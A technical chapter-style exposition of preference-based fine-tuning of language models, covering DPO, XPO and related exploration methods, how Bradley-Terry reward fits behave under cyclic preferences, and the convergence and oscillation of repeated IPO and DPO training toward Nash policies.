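A dueling bandit algorithm has few enough options to keep a separate estimate for every pair. A language model can write so many responses to one prompt that judges will never compare most of them. Most training methods therefore return to the assumption that every response has a reward and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Optimistic exploration has strong guarantees under that assumption. When the assumption fails, its behavior depends largely on how the rewards are fitted.

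### Direct preference optimization

For a single prompt, let J(π) be the average reward of policy π minus β times the KL penalty. The best policy, as explained earlier, is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + V,

where V is the same for every response and equals the highest value that J can reach. Any policy therefore carries an implied reward for each response, and V cancels when we subtract one reward from another.

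Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts the implied rewards straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. For each recorded comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the new policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The implied reward gap is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, so the policy predicts that the judge picks the winner 53.5% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy to make such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It makes the same assumption about judges as methods that use a reward network, although it doesn't have one.

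In online DPO, the current policy generates both responses in each round, a judge picks one, and the learner refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. This procedure does not encourage the policy to generate unusual responses.

### Why passive sampling can take exponentially long

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. Their example has only two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first

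½ e^(1/(8β))

rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best possible J. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. With β = 0.005, it is about 36 billion.

The cause is a good response that the reference policy almost never writes. If its reference probability is e^(−12.5), or about one in 270,000, then with β = 0.01 a policy that always wrote it would incur a KL penalty of only 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.125, which is worthwhile if the response is better by 1. But online DPO can't learn that the response is better until it samples it, and until then it has no data that would raise the response's probability. A small β lowers the penalty for large departures from the reference policy but doesn't help the learner find out which departures are worthwhile. The same bound applies to versions of DPO that collect comparisons in large batches, and to DPO on a fixed dataset.

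Two responses cannot form a cycle, so intransitive preferences do not cause this failure. The judge in the example follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

### XPO and its optimistic term

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), changes online DPO in two ways. In each round:

1. The current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other.
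2. A judge picks the better one, and XPO adds the result to its data.
3. XPO chooses the next policy by minimizing the DPO loss over all the data plus α times the sum of ln π(ỹ), where ỹ runs over all the responses that the reference policy has written so far and α sets the strength of the exploration.

The extra term rewards a policy for giving *low* probability to the reference policy's responses. This looks like a push for novelty, and it's less obvious why it should count as optimism. The formula for implied rewards gives the explanation. Rearranged, it reads

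β ln π(ỹ) = β ln π_ref(ỹ) + r(ỹ) − V.

The first term on the right is fixed, so lowering ln π(ỹ) means raising V − r(ỹ), the amount by which the best policy's value exceeds the reward of a typical reference response. Among policies that fit the data about equally well, XPO therefore favors the one whose implied rewards predict the largest improvement over the reference policy. The upper confidence bounds in the earlier bandit algorithms serve the same purpose but require a separate interval for each option or pair.

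Suppose the reference policy produces a familiar response R 99% of the time and a new response N 1% of the time, with β = 0.1, and nobody has yet compared them. The DPO loss is then the same for every belief about N. If N is as good as R, the best policy is the reference policy, and ln π(R) is −0.01. If N is better by 1, the best policy produces R less than 0.5% of the time, and ln π(R) is about −5.4. The extra term favors the belief with the lower ln π(R), so XPO tries N. Each time N then loses to R, the DPO loss increases by 0.62 more under the belief that N is better than under the belief that the two are equal. If α is small, enough defeats will outweigh the extra term, and the policy will return to R.

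Xie and colleagues prove that this exploration is efficient. The shortfall of any policy π from the best policy π* splits exactly into two parts:

J(π*) − J(π) = E_ref[β ln π(y) − β ln π*(y)] + E_π[e(y)] − E_ref[e(y)],

where e(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) is the error in the policy's implied reward, and the subscripts name the policy that writes y. The optimistic term holds down the first part. The rest is an error in the implied reward gap between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, which is exactly the kind of pair that XPO shows to the judge. If the error is large, the new comparison is informative.

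With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy that XPO produces in T rounds has a shortfall of at most order

(R + R′) e^(2R) √(C ln(NT/δ) ln²T / T).

Here R is the range of the true rewards, R′ limits the implied rewards, and N is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The coverability C is the smallest number for which one distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any available policy gives it. In the two-response example, C is at most 2 because giving each response probability 1/2 meets this condition. The bound improves on online DPO by having no factor of e^(1/β).

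The theorem assumes that the best policy is among those available and that the learner can find the minimum in step 3, which probably gets harder as β shrinks. It also assumes that the second response comes from a fixed policy or from certain mixtures of past policies. If the current policy generates both responses, XPO can fail to explore.

### Relatives of XPO

Two methods appeared at almost the same time as XPO. Self-exploring language models (SELM) and value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) also add an exploration bonus to DPO. According to Xie and colleagues, SELM came without a guarantee on the number of comparisons, and VPO's guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features and grows exponentially with 1/β. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe all three methods by one formula.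 The learner chooses the reward function r that maximizes

(log-likelihood of the recorded choices) + α × (the highest J possible if r is correct).

Chen and colleagues object to the factor e^(2R) in XPO's bound, which comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. A response that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time differ in reward by 2.3, but a judge comparing each with the reference will make almost the same choices. To turn an error in probability into an error in reward, a proof has to divide by the slope of the curve, which is tiny there. Since the shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, a factor of e^(2R) in the bound becomes e^(4R) in the number of comparisons needed. If rewards range over 5 units, so that the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, e^(4R) is about 500 million.

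Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the bonus for a high reward with a bonus for a high predicted winning rate against a second policy, the sampler, which writes the other response. The sampler starts as the reference policy. After a fixed number of rounds, SE-POPO replaces it with the policy it has just learned and starts again. The current policy therefore always faces an opponent of roughly its own strength, and the judge's choices stay informative. With about R such stages, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best reward is of order

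d R⁷ ln N / ε²,

apart from further logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences. For a range of 5, R⁷ is about 78,000. The constants in the two bounds are unknown, so the comparison only shows how differently they grow.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to a different feature of these bonuses, which is that they depend on averages over the current policy's responses. If a few unlucky comparisons make a type of response look bad, the policy stops writing it, and the bonus has little to say about it afterwards. Their method, DEPO, describes each pair of responses by a vector ψ, the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. It adds up what past comparisons have covered in a matrix V_t = λI + Σψψᵀ, where λ is a small constant and I is the identity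 matrix. The bonus for a new pair then contains the radius

b = (confidence width) × √(ψᵀ V_t⁻¹ ψ),

which is large when past comparisons say little about pairs like this one. DEPO thus comes closest to the confidence intervals of the bandit algorithms. Its regret bound is tighter when the comparisons cover the features more evenly.

### Where the proofs use the Bradley-Terry model

All of these proofs assume that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they would fail without it. In XPO, J depends on the reward r, so without a reward the shortfall that the theorem bounds is undefined. XPO's last step, which returns the policy with the highest J from all its rounds, is undefined for the same reason. The proofs also use the model to link prediction to policy quality. If judges follow it, the implied reward gaps of π* are exactly the log-odds behind the judges' choices, so the best policy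 is also the best predictor, and a learner that keeps improving its predictions must approach it. If the judges' preferences form a cycle, no policy predicts their choices correctly, so there is no π* for the fit to approach.

SE-POPO measures progress in winning rates, which are defined even without a reward. But its proof converts winning rates into rewards at the end. SE-POPO also needs about R stages because each new sampler improves on the last by a constant amount of reward until little improvement is left. If preferences form a cycle in which C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, a learner that starts at A can beat its previous sampler at every stage and still return to A.

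The step is easiest to see in DEPO. Suppose each response in the five-response example has its own feature, and the learner has compared A with B and B with C many times but never A with C. The radius for A against C is then only about 1.4 times the radius for a pair it has compared directly, because the two comparisons together determine the reward gap between A and C. This saves a lot of data if rewards exist. In the example, A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time each, so the learner becomes very confident that A beats C 94% of the time, but A actually wins 20% of the time. RUCB could not make this mistake because it keeps a separate interval for each pair.

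The theorems therefore neither guarantee that optimistic exploration succeeds when preferences are cyclic nor imply that it fails. Both Xie and colleagues and Chen and colleagues leave general preferences to future work.

### What a reward fit converges to

A learner can still fit rewards to cyclic preferences. Fang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as misspecified in this case, but the fit has a definite limit. Let w(i,j) be the share of comparisons that pair i with j. With unlimited data, the learner maximizes the average log-likelihood, and setting its derivative to zero gives one equation for each response i:

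Σ_j w(i,j) [P(i,j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))] = 0.

The fitted model predicts the right total number of wins for each response against the responses it was compared with. It can be wrong about every pair, as long as each response's errors cancel. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, notes that this solution exists and is unique, up to a constant added to all rewards, as long as the comparisons link all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1.

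If every pair is equally common, the weights cancel, and each response's fitted win probabilities must add up to the same total as its real ones. The fitted total rises with the reward, so a response with a higher total has a higher reward. The fit therefore ranks responses by Borda score, whether or not the preference matrix is cyclic. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, credit this theorem to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

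In the five-response example, the winner is D. If we set the rewards of A, B and C to zero, the equations give rewards of 0.16 for D and −0.58 for E.

| Pair | Real winning rate | Fitted winning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, B against C, C against A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| D against A, B or C | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| A, B or C against E | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| D against E | 0.95 | 0.68 |

D's real rates add up to 3 × 0.45 + 0.95 = 2.30, and so do its fitted rates. The fit contains no cycle, and in it D narrowly beats three responses that in reality narrowly beat D. With β = 0.02 and a reference policy that writes all five responses equally often, D's lead of 0.16 is enough that the trained policy would write D 99.9% of the time.

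The theorem covers maximum likelihood, which both DPO and ordinary reward models use. Other ways of fitting scores can give other rankings. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that with n options, a departure of order 1/√n from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model is enough to make the model's ranking differ from the Borda ranking. Their result does not contradict the theorem because they use spectral methods, which compute scores from a random walk over the options.

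Xing gives an example in which the fit goes wrong without any cycle. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, so A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The fit nevertheless ranks B first. Xing explains such data by limited attention. A may be the best response and C the worst, with raters noticing the difference between B and C much more easily than A's advantages. A pair can come out near 50–50 because the responses are equally good or because the raters can't see the difference, and a learner can't tell which from the labels alone.

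Xing also calculates the loss from fitting a reward model. When preferences are fairly weak, one can split the log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic remainder that no scores can represent, and the loss per comparison is about one eighth of the average squared remainder. Among A, B and C, the log-odds consist entirely of the remainder, and a direct calculation gives a loss of 0.28 bits per comparison.

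Xing analyzed Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. The circulating part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley-Terry model was correct (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that no set of scores fits the votes exactly, but it does not prove a cycle, and no individual trio of models stood out. The votes also pool many prompts. The Bradley-Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, more than half of which was probably noise, so it seems adequate for ranking whole models.

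### Exploration changes the answer

The Borda theorem assumes that every pair is compared equally often, but a learner that explores chooses which pairs to compare. Xiao and colleagues mention that Noothigattu and colleagues used unequal numbers of comparisons to show that a fitted model can contradict a clear majority ranking. The five-response example shows how strong this effect can be. The illustrative calculation below uses the equation above and does not come from any of these papers.

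| Comparisons in the data | Fitted reward of A, B and C, minus D's |
|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | −0.16 |
| Each pair with D five times as often as each other pair | 0 |
| Only pairs that include D | +0.20 |
| Every pair except those that include E | +0.20 |

When every comparison includes D, the fitted rewards reproduce the 55% winning rates of A, B and C exactly. Each of the three gets a reward ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, higher than D's. With β = 0.02, the policy then almost never writes D and splits evenly between A, B and C. This even split is the von Neumann winner only because the example is symmetrical. The data contain no comparisons among A, B and C, so the policy would split evenly even if the cycle were lopsided.

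The judges' preferences are the same in every row of the table. The rows differ only in the comparisons the learner chooses, which depend on its policy and therefore on the earlier fit. If D looks promising in that fit, the learner will write D more often, and the comparisons it then collects will count against D.

XPO softens this effect because it keeps all its data. In XPO, a pair's share of the comparisons is proportional to

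π̄(i) π_ref(j) + π̄(j) π_ref(i),

where π̄ is the average of the policies used so far. Suppose the reference policy writes all five responses equally often, and so does the current policy for the first 1,000 rounds. D then leads by 0.16. If β is very small, the policy switches to D, and every informative comparison from then on includes D. After another 1,000 rounds, D's lead has shrunk to 0.04, and after 1,600 it is gone. A learner that refitted only on its latest batch would have turned against D after one batch.

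Keeping old data slows the reversal but doesn't prevent it. The policy doesn't switch to A, B and C permanently either, because D regains its lead as comparisons with D become less common. As β shrinks, the calculation has a resting point where the policy gives D half the probability and A, B and C a sixth each. The four fitted rewards are equal there, and giving D slightly more probability would put the others ahead, while giving it slightly less would put D ahead. The calculation ignores sampling noise and XPO's bonus, which shrinks as 1/√T in the theorem. Real training might circle around such a point for a long time before it settles, if it settles at all.

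This resting point is none of the winners defined earlier. A, B and C each beat it 52.5% of the time, so it is harder to exploit than D alone but easier than the even mixture of A, B and C. The point XPO reaches under cyclic preferences also depends partly on the reference policy it starts from. If that policy never produced E, neither would the trained policy, and D would trail by 0.20 from the start.

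None of this requires optimism, since any method that learns from its own responses changes its own data. But an exploration bonus that works as intended moves the comparisons away from the reference policy's usual responses faster, and when preferences are cyclic, this also changes what the fitted reward model estimates.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues defend reward learning, which can pass over a Condorcet winner if it ranks by Borda score, yet works well in practice. They suggest that it works well because developers rarely pay for more than one label per comparison. With a single label, the recorded winning rate is either 0 or 1.

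If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, a response's Borda score in the data is its number of wins divided by its number of opponents, so ranking by Borda score is the same as ranking by wins. A response that wins all its comparisons comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that under this condition reward learning finds the Condorcet winner if one exists, and recovers the full ranking if the labels form one.

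The winner in this theorem is the response that wins in the recorded labels, which may not be the one most judges prefer. Among A, D and E in the example, A is the Condorcet winner. But with one label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time, while D wins both 43% of the time, so reward learning is more likely to rank D first than to rank A first. In another 25% of cases, the three labels form a cycle by chance.

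Averaging over many prompts doesn't help, because a response's expected number of wins is the sum of its winning probabilities, which is its Borda score up to a constant factor. A reward network that learns from thousands of similar prompts with one label per pair effectively averages over those labels, so it should move back towards the Borda ranking. The theorem does not cover this case because it treats each prompt's responses separately.

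The assumption also fits some pipelines better than others. Xiao and colleagues cite a procedure in which a labeler ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking always has a winner, so the theorem applies, but the winner is one labeler's favorite. Online DPO and XPO usually collect a single pair per prompt and leave all other pairs unlabeled.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training on the majority vote as a single label. They call this Copeland RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and prove that the fitted rewards then rank responses by the number of opponents they beat. In the five-response example this removes D's advantage, because D's 95% win rate against E now counts no more than A's 55% win rate against D. But a response that beats every other one has no finite best reward, because a higher reward always fits its record slightly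 better. In practice the size of its lead would depend on when training stops, and XPO's bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

Neither version resolves a cycle of preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in the labels, reward learning gives all three the same reward, as Xiao and colleagues note. The best policy then writes them in the same proportions as the reference policy, however small β is. If the reference policy writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the trained policy will too, and a policy that always writes C will beat it about three times in four.

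## Analysis and simulation of repeated training under cycles

In most of the calculations so far, the learner keeps its old comparisons. Suppose instead that it trains each round only on comparisons with its current favourite. In the five-response example, C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, each 80% of the time, so the favourite changes from A to C to B and back to A. A developer who tested each model only against its predecessor would see a series of 80% win rates and might mistake the cycle for steady progress.

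In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work out when repeated training cycles in this way and when it settles. They mainly study a DPO-related method whose solution has a simple formula.

### Identity Preference Optimization

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023. It does without the Bradley-Terry model and works with winning probabilities directly. Let μ be the sampling distribution, from which the responses in the training data come. IPO looks for the policy π that maximizes

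(average probability of beating a response drawn from μ) − β KL(π, π_ref).

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the loss that achieves this. For a comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, it is

[ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β)]².

Each comparison pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards 1/(2β) in the winner's favour. If i beats j with probability P(i,j), the average target for i's log-ratio minus j's is (P(i,j) − ½)/β. With β = 0.1 and a winning probability of 0.8, the target is 3, so training pushes the ratio of i's probability to j's towards about 20 times its value under the reference policy. The target never exceeds 1/(2β), even for a response that always wins, whereas DPO would widen that response's gap without limit.

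Fitting all these targets at once by least squares has an exact solution:

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp((Pμ)(i)/β), where (Pμ)(i) = Σ_j P(i,j) μ(j).

The quantity (Pμ)(i) is the rate at which response i beats opponents drawn from μ. If μ is uniform, ranking responses by this rate is the same as ranking them by Borda score. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how opponents are sampled, as it does with a fitted reward model.

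### Two settings that close the loop

In repeated training, each model affects the next model's training data and often its reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe this influence with two numbers between 0 and 1.

- α is how far the reference policy follows the current model. With α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and with α = 1 each round's model becomes the next round's reference. In between, the reference is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the model in round t.
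- λ is the share of responses that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source π_0, such as an earlier model, so the sampling distribution is μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0.

Both are realistic. Developers commonly mix fresh and old data, and a widely used training library from the company Hugging Face can refresh the reference during training. Putting the two settings into IPO's formula gives the update

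π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α π_ref(i)^(1−α) exp((Pμ_t)(i)/β).

This assumes that every round has unlimited data and that training finds the exact optimum. With α = 0, λ = 1 and a small β, it reproduces the circle described above. If β = 0.05 and the reference policy produces all five responses equally often, training goes from a model that always writes A to one that writes C more than 99% of the time, and then to one that almost always writes B.

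### When the even mixture is unstable

Suppose there are only three responses, A, B and C, and each beats the next in the cycle with probability ½ + a. If π_ref and π_0 are both uniform, training keeps the model uniform, because every response wins half the time against a uniform mixture. The remaining question is whether a model that starts slightly away from uniform returns to it.

Let d_A, d_B and d_C be small departures of the three probabilities from one third, which must add up to zero. Write s for λ/β. To a close approximation, the next round's departure for A is

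α d_A + (as/3)(d_B − d_C),

and the same rule holds for B and C with the letters moved round. The α term is what the refreshed reference carries over. The other term arises because A does better when the model writes more of B, which A beats, and less of C, which beats A.

Call the operation that turns d_A into d_B − d_C a twist. Applying it twice gives (d_C − d_A) − (d_A − d_B), which equals −3d_A because the departures add up to zero. An operation whose square is −3 has eigenvalues ±i√3, where i is now the imaginary unit. The whole update therefore has eigenvalues

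α ± i as/√3.

Multiplying by a complex number rotates and stretches, so the model moves round the even mixture while its distance from it changes by a constant factor each round. The square of that factor is α² + a²s²/3. If it is greater than 1, the model spirals outwards. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that the even mixture is unstable whenever

α² + a²s²/3 > 1.

With π_ref fixed and α below 1, the even mixture is the only policy that another round of training leaves unchanged, so the model cannot settle on any other.

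In the running example, a is 0.3. With α = 0, the mixture is unstable once s exceeds about 5.8, which means β below 0.17 when λ = 1. With α = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 2.5. With α = 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive s, so no choice of β or λ makes the mixture stable.

The instability can be slow to develop, though. With α = 1, λ = 1 and β = 1, a small departure takes about 47 rounds to double, so a developer who stops after five rounds would not notice it. With β = 0.1, the departure doubles every round.

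### A condition that guarantees convergence

Chen and colleagues also prove that training converges from any starting point, for any preference matrix, if

α + (s/2)‖P − ½‖ < 1.

Here P − ½ is the table of winning margins, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The proof compares the difference between two models' log-probabilities before and after one round. The reference preserves a share α of the difference. Turning log-probabilities into probabilities shrinks a difference by at least half, and the margins and s then magnify what is left. If the total is below 1, each round brings any two starting models closer together, and they converge to the same model.

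For the three-cycle, the stretching factor is a√3. The table shows what the two conditions imply when a = 0.3.

| α | Converges from any start if s is below | Even mixture unstable if s is above | The same two limits for β, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.26 and 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 0.52 and 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 2.6 and 0.40 |
| 1 | No guarantee | 0 | None |

Between the two limits, a model that starts close enough to the even mixture returns to it, but the theorems don't rule out lasting cycles from a distant start. The gap between the limits has two causes. Near the even mixture, the conversion to probabilities shrinks differences to a third, but the proof must allow for the worst case, a half. The proof also adds the sizes of the two effects, although in a cycle they act at right angles, so their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares.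 This is why the gap is so wide when α is 0.9.

The stretching factor measures how strong the preferences are, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of how cyclic they are. Two responses cannot form a cycle, but if one always wins, the factor is 0.5, almost the same as the three-cycle's 0.52. The guarantee also becomes very demanding when there are many responses. In the worst case, 100 responses with α = 0 and λ = 1 require β to be about 25, a penalty so heavy that training could change the odds between two responses by at most 4%.

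### Smaller steps and older data

The circling does not mean that the learner lacks a target. With α = 0 and λ = 1, the policy that reproduces itself satisfies

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp((Pπ)(i)/β).

Calandriello and colleagues show that this policy is the Nash policy for KL weight β. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a family of training methods is designed to reach this fixed point. The fixed point exists and is unique even when preferences are cyclic, but a learner that solves each round completely can overshoot it in every round.

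If α is above 0, the same equation holds with β(1 − α) in place of β, so α = 0 and β = 0.1 give the same resting point as α = 0.9 and β = 1. In the three-cycle with a = 0.3, the first setting multiplies a small departure from that point by 1.73 each round, and the second multiplies it by 0.92. Only the second setting reaches the resting point, because it takes smaller steps.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) proves that small enough steps of this kind converge for any preference matrix. For a target KL weight of 0.1, the guarantee requires a β of about 5 and an α of about 0.98. The KL distance to the Nash policy then at least halves about every 70 rounds. Calandriello and colleagues' online version of IPO also takes gradient steps instead of solving each round in full, so the thresholds above don't apply to it directly.

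Keeping old comparisons, rather than discarding each batch after use, also helps. Chen and colleagues assume that each round uses only newly collected comparisons, whereas the version of online DPO described earlier refits to all the comparisons so far. Repeating the eigenvalue calculation for IPO with pooled data, a fixed reference and λ = 1 shows that small departures eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t for any β. When the model swings towards C, the comparisons collected while it was at A and B still count, so the next swing is smaller.

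### The HelpSteer simulation

Chen and colleagues tested their analysis on Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, in which people scored individual responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They built 7,497 sets, each with four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one of the five criteria at random and set P(i,j) to σ(score of i − score of j), using the scores on that criterion.

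This produced 118 matrices with a cycle and 4,924 that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers left out the rest. Only 1.6% of all the sets had a cycle, even though the construction makes cycles more likely. That figure is weak evidence about human preferences, because the criterion changes from pair to pair, as in the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier. If a rater drew a new criterion for every comparison, even of the same pair, the probabilities would instead be averages over the five criteria.

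Each simulation ran for 3,000 rounds from a uniform start. In the cyclic matrices, the average variation in each response's probability over time grew with both α and s. This variation differed greatly between matrices when α and s were high, so the threshold for a symmetric three-cycle is only a guide to other cyclic matrices.

We can check the formula directly on one example, in which three responses form a cycle with winning probabilities of 0.73 (so a = 0.23) and a weaker fourth response never beats any of them. If we ignore the fourth, the formula predicts instability above s = 6.7 when α = 0.45, and the simulation oscillates at s = 8. Chen and colleagues also report oscillation at α = 0.9 with s = 0.4, but the 0.4 is probably a misprint for 4.0, because the formula gives a threshold of 3.3 and oscillations should die out at 0.4.

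They then replaced the exact probabilities with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair. The oscillations persisted, but the runs were at different points in the cycle, so averaging them made the swings look smaller than they were. Each run kept the same estimates throughout, so the test covers errors in a fixed preference matrix but not the fresh noise that new labels would add every round.

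### Collapse when preferences are transitive

The same settings that make a model circle under cyclic preferences make it concentrate on one response when preferences are strongly transitive. With α = 1, every round multiplies the odds in favour of the best response, and Chen and colleagues prove that its probability tends to 1.

With α below 1, the gains level off at the point they would reach with a fixed reference and a KL weight of β(1 − α). A developer who sets α to 0.9 in effect cuts the KL weight to a tenth of β, perhaps without realizing it. In the earlier example with two responses, a cut of that size raised the odds in favour of the better one from about 2.7 to about 22,000.

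In the simulations, the strongly transitive matrices showed this collapse at high values of α and s. Chen and colleagues list heavy use of the model's own responses among the causes of collapse, but raising λ alone slightly increased the final variety of responses. The main causes in these runs seem to be a small β and a reference that follows the model.

### What carries over to DPO

Online DPO can circle in the same way, and it does so at a larger KL weight. For the symmetric three-cycle, Chen and colleagues derive the condition

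α² + 16a²s²/3 ≥ 1.

DPO's critical s is a quarter of IPO's because DPO works with log-odds, which change four times as fast as probabilities near one half. With a = 0.3, the threshold is about 1.4 for α = 0 and 0.63 for α = 0.9. If β = 0.1, λ = 1 and the reference is fixed, the even mixture is unstable under DPO when each response beats the next more than about 54% of the time, compared with 67% for IPO.

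The guarantee of convergence is also much weaker for DPO. In the three-response case with λ = 0.5, it requires s to be below 0.007 at best, about 1/200 of the value at which instability sets in. Nobody has shown what happens in most of the range between these two values. In the HelpSteer simulations, a smaller β or a larger λ clearly strengthened DPO's oscillations, while α made little difference.

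DPO and IPO also generally have different stationary points. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the Nash policy is a stationary point of online DPO only if the two are evenly matched. In a symmetric cycle, both methods have the same stationary point, the even mixture, but this is a special case. Stabilizing online DPO would therefore not, in general, make it find the Nash policy.

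### The average policy and the final policy

Circling is compatible with a weaker kind of convergence. If α = 1 and λ = 1, IPO's update simply adds (Pπ_t)(i)/β to the log-probability of i, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses. After T rounds, the log of the odds of i against j has therefore changed by exactly

(T/β) [(Pπ̄)(i) − (Pπ̄)(j)],

where π̄ is the average of all the policies so far. If A had a lasting advantage over B against this average, the log-odds would grow in proportion to T. In a cycle the advantage keeps reversing, and the log-odds grow more slowly than that. The difference in brackets must then shrink towards zero, and the same holds for the other pairs. The average approaches the mixture against which A, B and C all do equally well, which is the von Neumann winner, even as the individual policies swing more and more widely.

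Liu and colleagues point out that iterated IPO follows this rule, known as multiplicative weights, so its average policy converges while its latest policy diverges. Sparring bandits behave much the same, as the earlier rock-paper-scissors experiment shows. A bandit can easily play its average policy by drawing a past round at random and using that round's mixture. For a language model, this means keeping every version available and picking one at random for each request. Liu and colleagues consider this very inefficient and have never seen anyone do it. Averaging the networks' weights would be more efficient, but it doesn't average their response probabilities.

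Developers normally deploy the last model. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) does so and calls it common practice, but its algorithm has a guarantee for the last policy, which plain iterated IPO lacks. For methods without such a guarantee, a theorem about the average policy implies little about the model users get.

The average isn't always a good policy either. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. With α = 0, λ = 1 and a very small β, the favourite still moves from A to C to B, one round at each. The average policy is then an even mixture of the three, and A beats it 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner gives two thirds of the weight to C. The favourable result for averages depends on each policy building on all the earlier ones, which doesn't happen when a learner has a fixed reference and uses only fresh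 data.

### Adding optimism

None of these dynamics includes an optimism bonus. The analysis assumes the preference matrix is known, so there is no uncertainty for a bonus to reward. The circling is therefore separate from the failure to explore that XPO addresses, and more information about the preferences would not stop it.

When the learner has to estimate the matrix, a bonus changes which responses it compares. If the bonus spreads the comparisons over more responses, it acts somewhat like a lower λ and should make the model steadier at first. The bonus fades as data accumulate, and stability then depends on α, β and λ. A learner that measured uncertainty only from the latest batch could do worse. While it produced mostly A, its estimates for B and C would become uncertain again, and the bonus would then push it toward the next response in the cycle.

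Experiments with and without a bonus have found only small differences so far. In the simulations of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), a learner that sampled from its current best policy converged at about the same rate as an optimistic one, under both the Bradley-Terry model and general preferences. The optimistic learner had slightly lower regret.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a learner without a bonus can have bounded total regret when regret is measured by the true reward of its top-ranked response. That learner keeps its reference fixed and pools all its data, both of which also dampen cycles. But the proof assumes that the learner's candidate reward functions include the true one and that the best response leads by a clear margin. The first assumption fails under cyclic preferences because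 no reward function can represent them.

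## Theorems on the Nash equilibrium as the target

Since no reward function can represent a cycle, a developer can leave out the reward and train directly on winning probabilities. The target is then a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed this for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They first train a preference model, a network that estimates P(i,j) from a prompt and two responses. They then look for the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

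In the five-response example, the fitted rewards changed with the choice of pairs in the data, although the judges' preferences stayed the same. A flexible preference model avoids this weakness of reward models when data is unlimited, because it estimates P(i,j) correctly however often each pair occurs. Its accuracy still depends on which pairs the judges have compared when data is limited.

### The preference game

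Let P(π,π′) be the probability that a response from policy π beats a response from policy π′. In the preference game, one player chooses π and receives P(π,π′), and the other chooses π′ and receives the rest. With a KL penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

V(π,π′) = P(π,π′) − β KL(π,π_ref) + β KL(π′,π_ref).

Each player loses payoff for their own distance from the reference policy, and the other player gains the same amount, so the two payoffs still add up to one.

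An equilibrium exists by the general minimax theorem, because V is concave in π and convex in π′. The players have the same options and payoffs, so swapping their policies in an equilibrium gives another equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, any equilibrium policy of one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other, so both players can use the same policy. If β > 0, they must use the same policy in equilibrium, because each policy then has only one best reply.

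The equilibrium is also unique when β is above zero. In logarithms, the fixed-point equation from the previous section is

β ln(π(i)/π_ref(i)) = (Pπ)(i) + c

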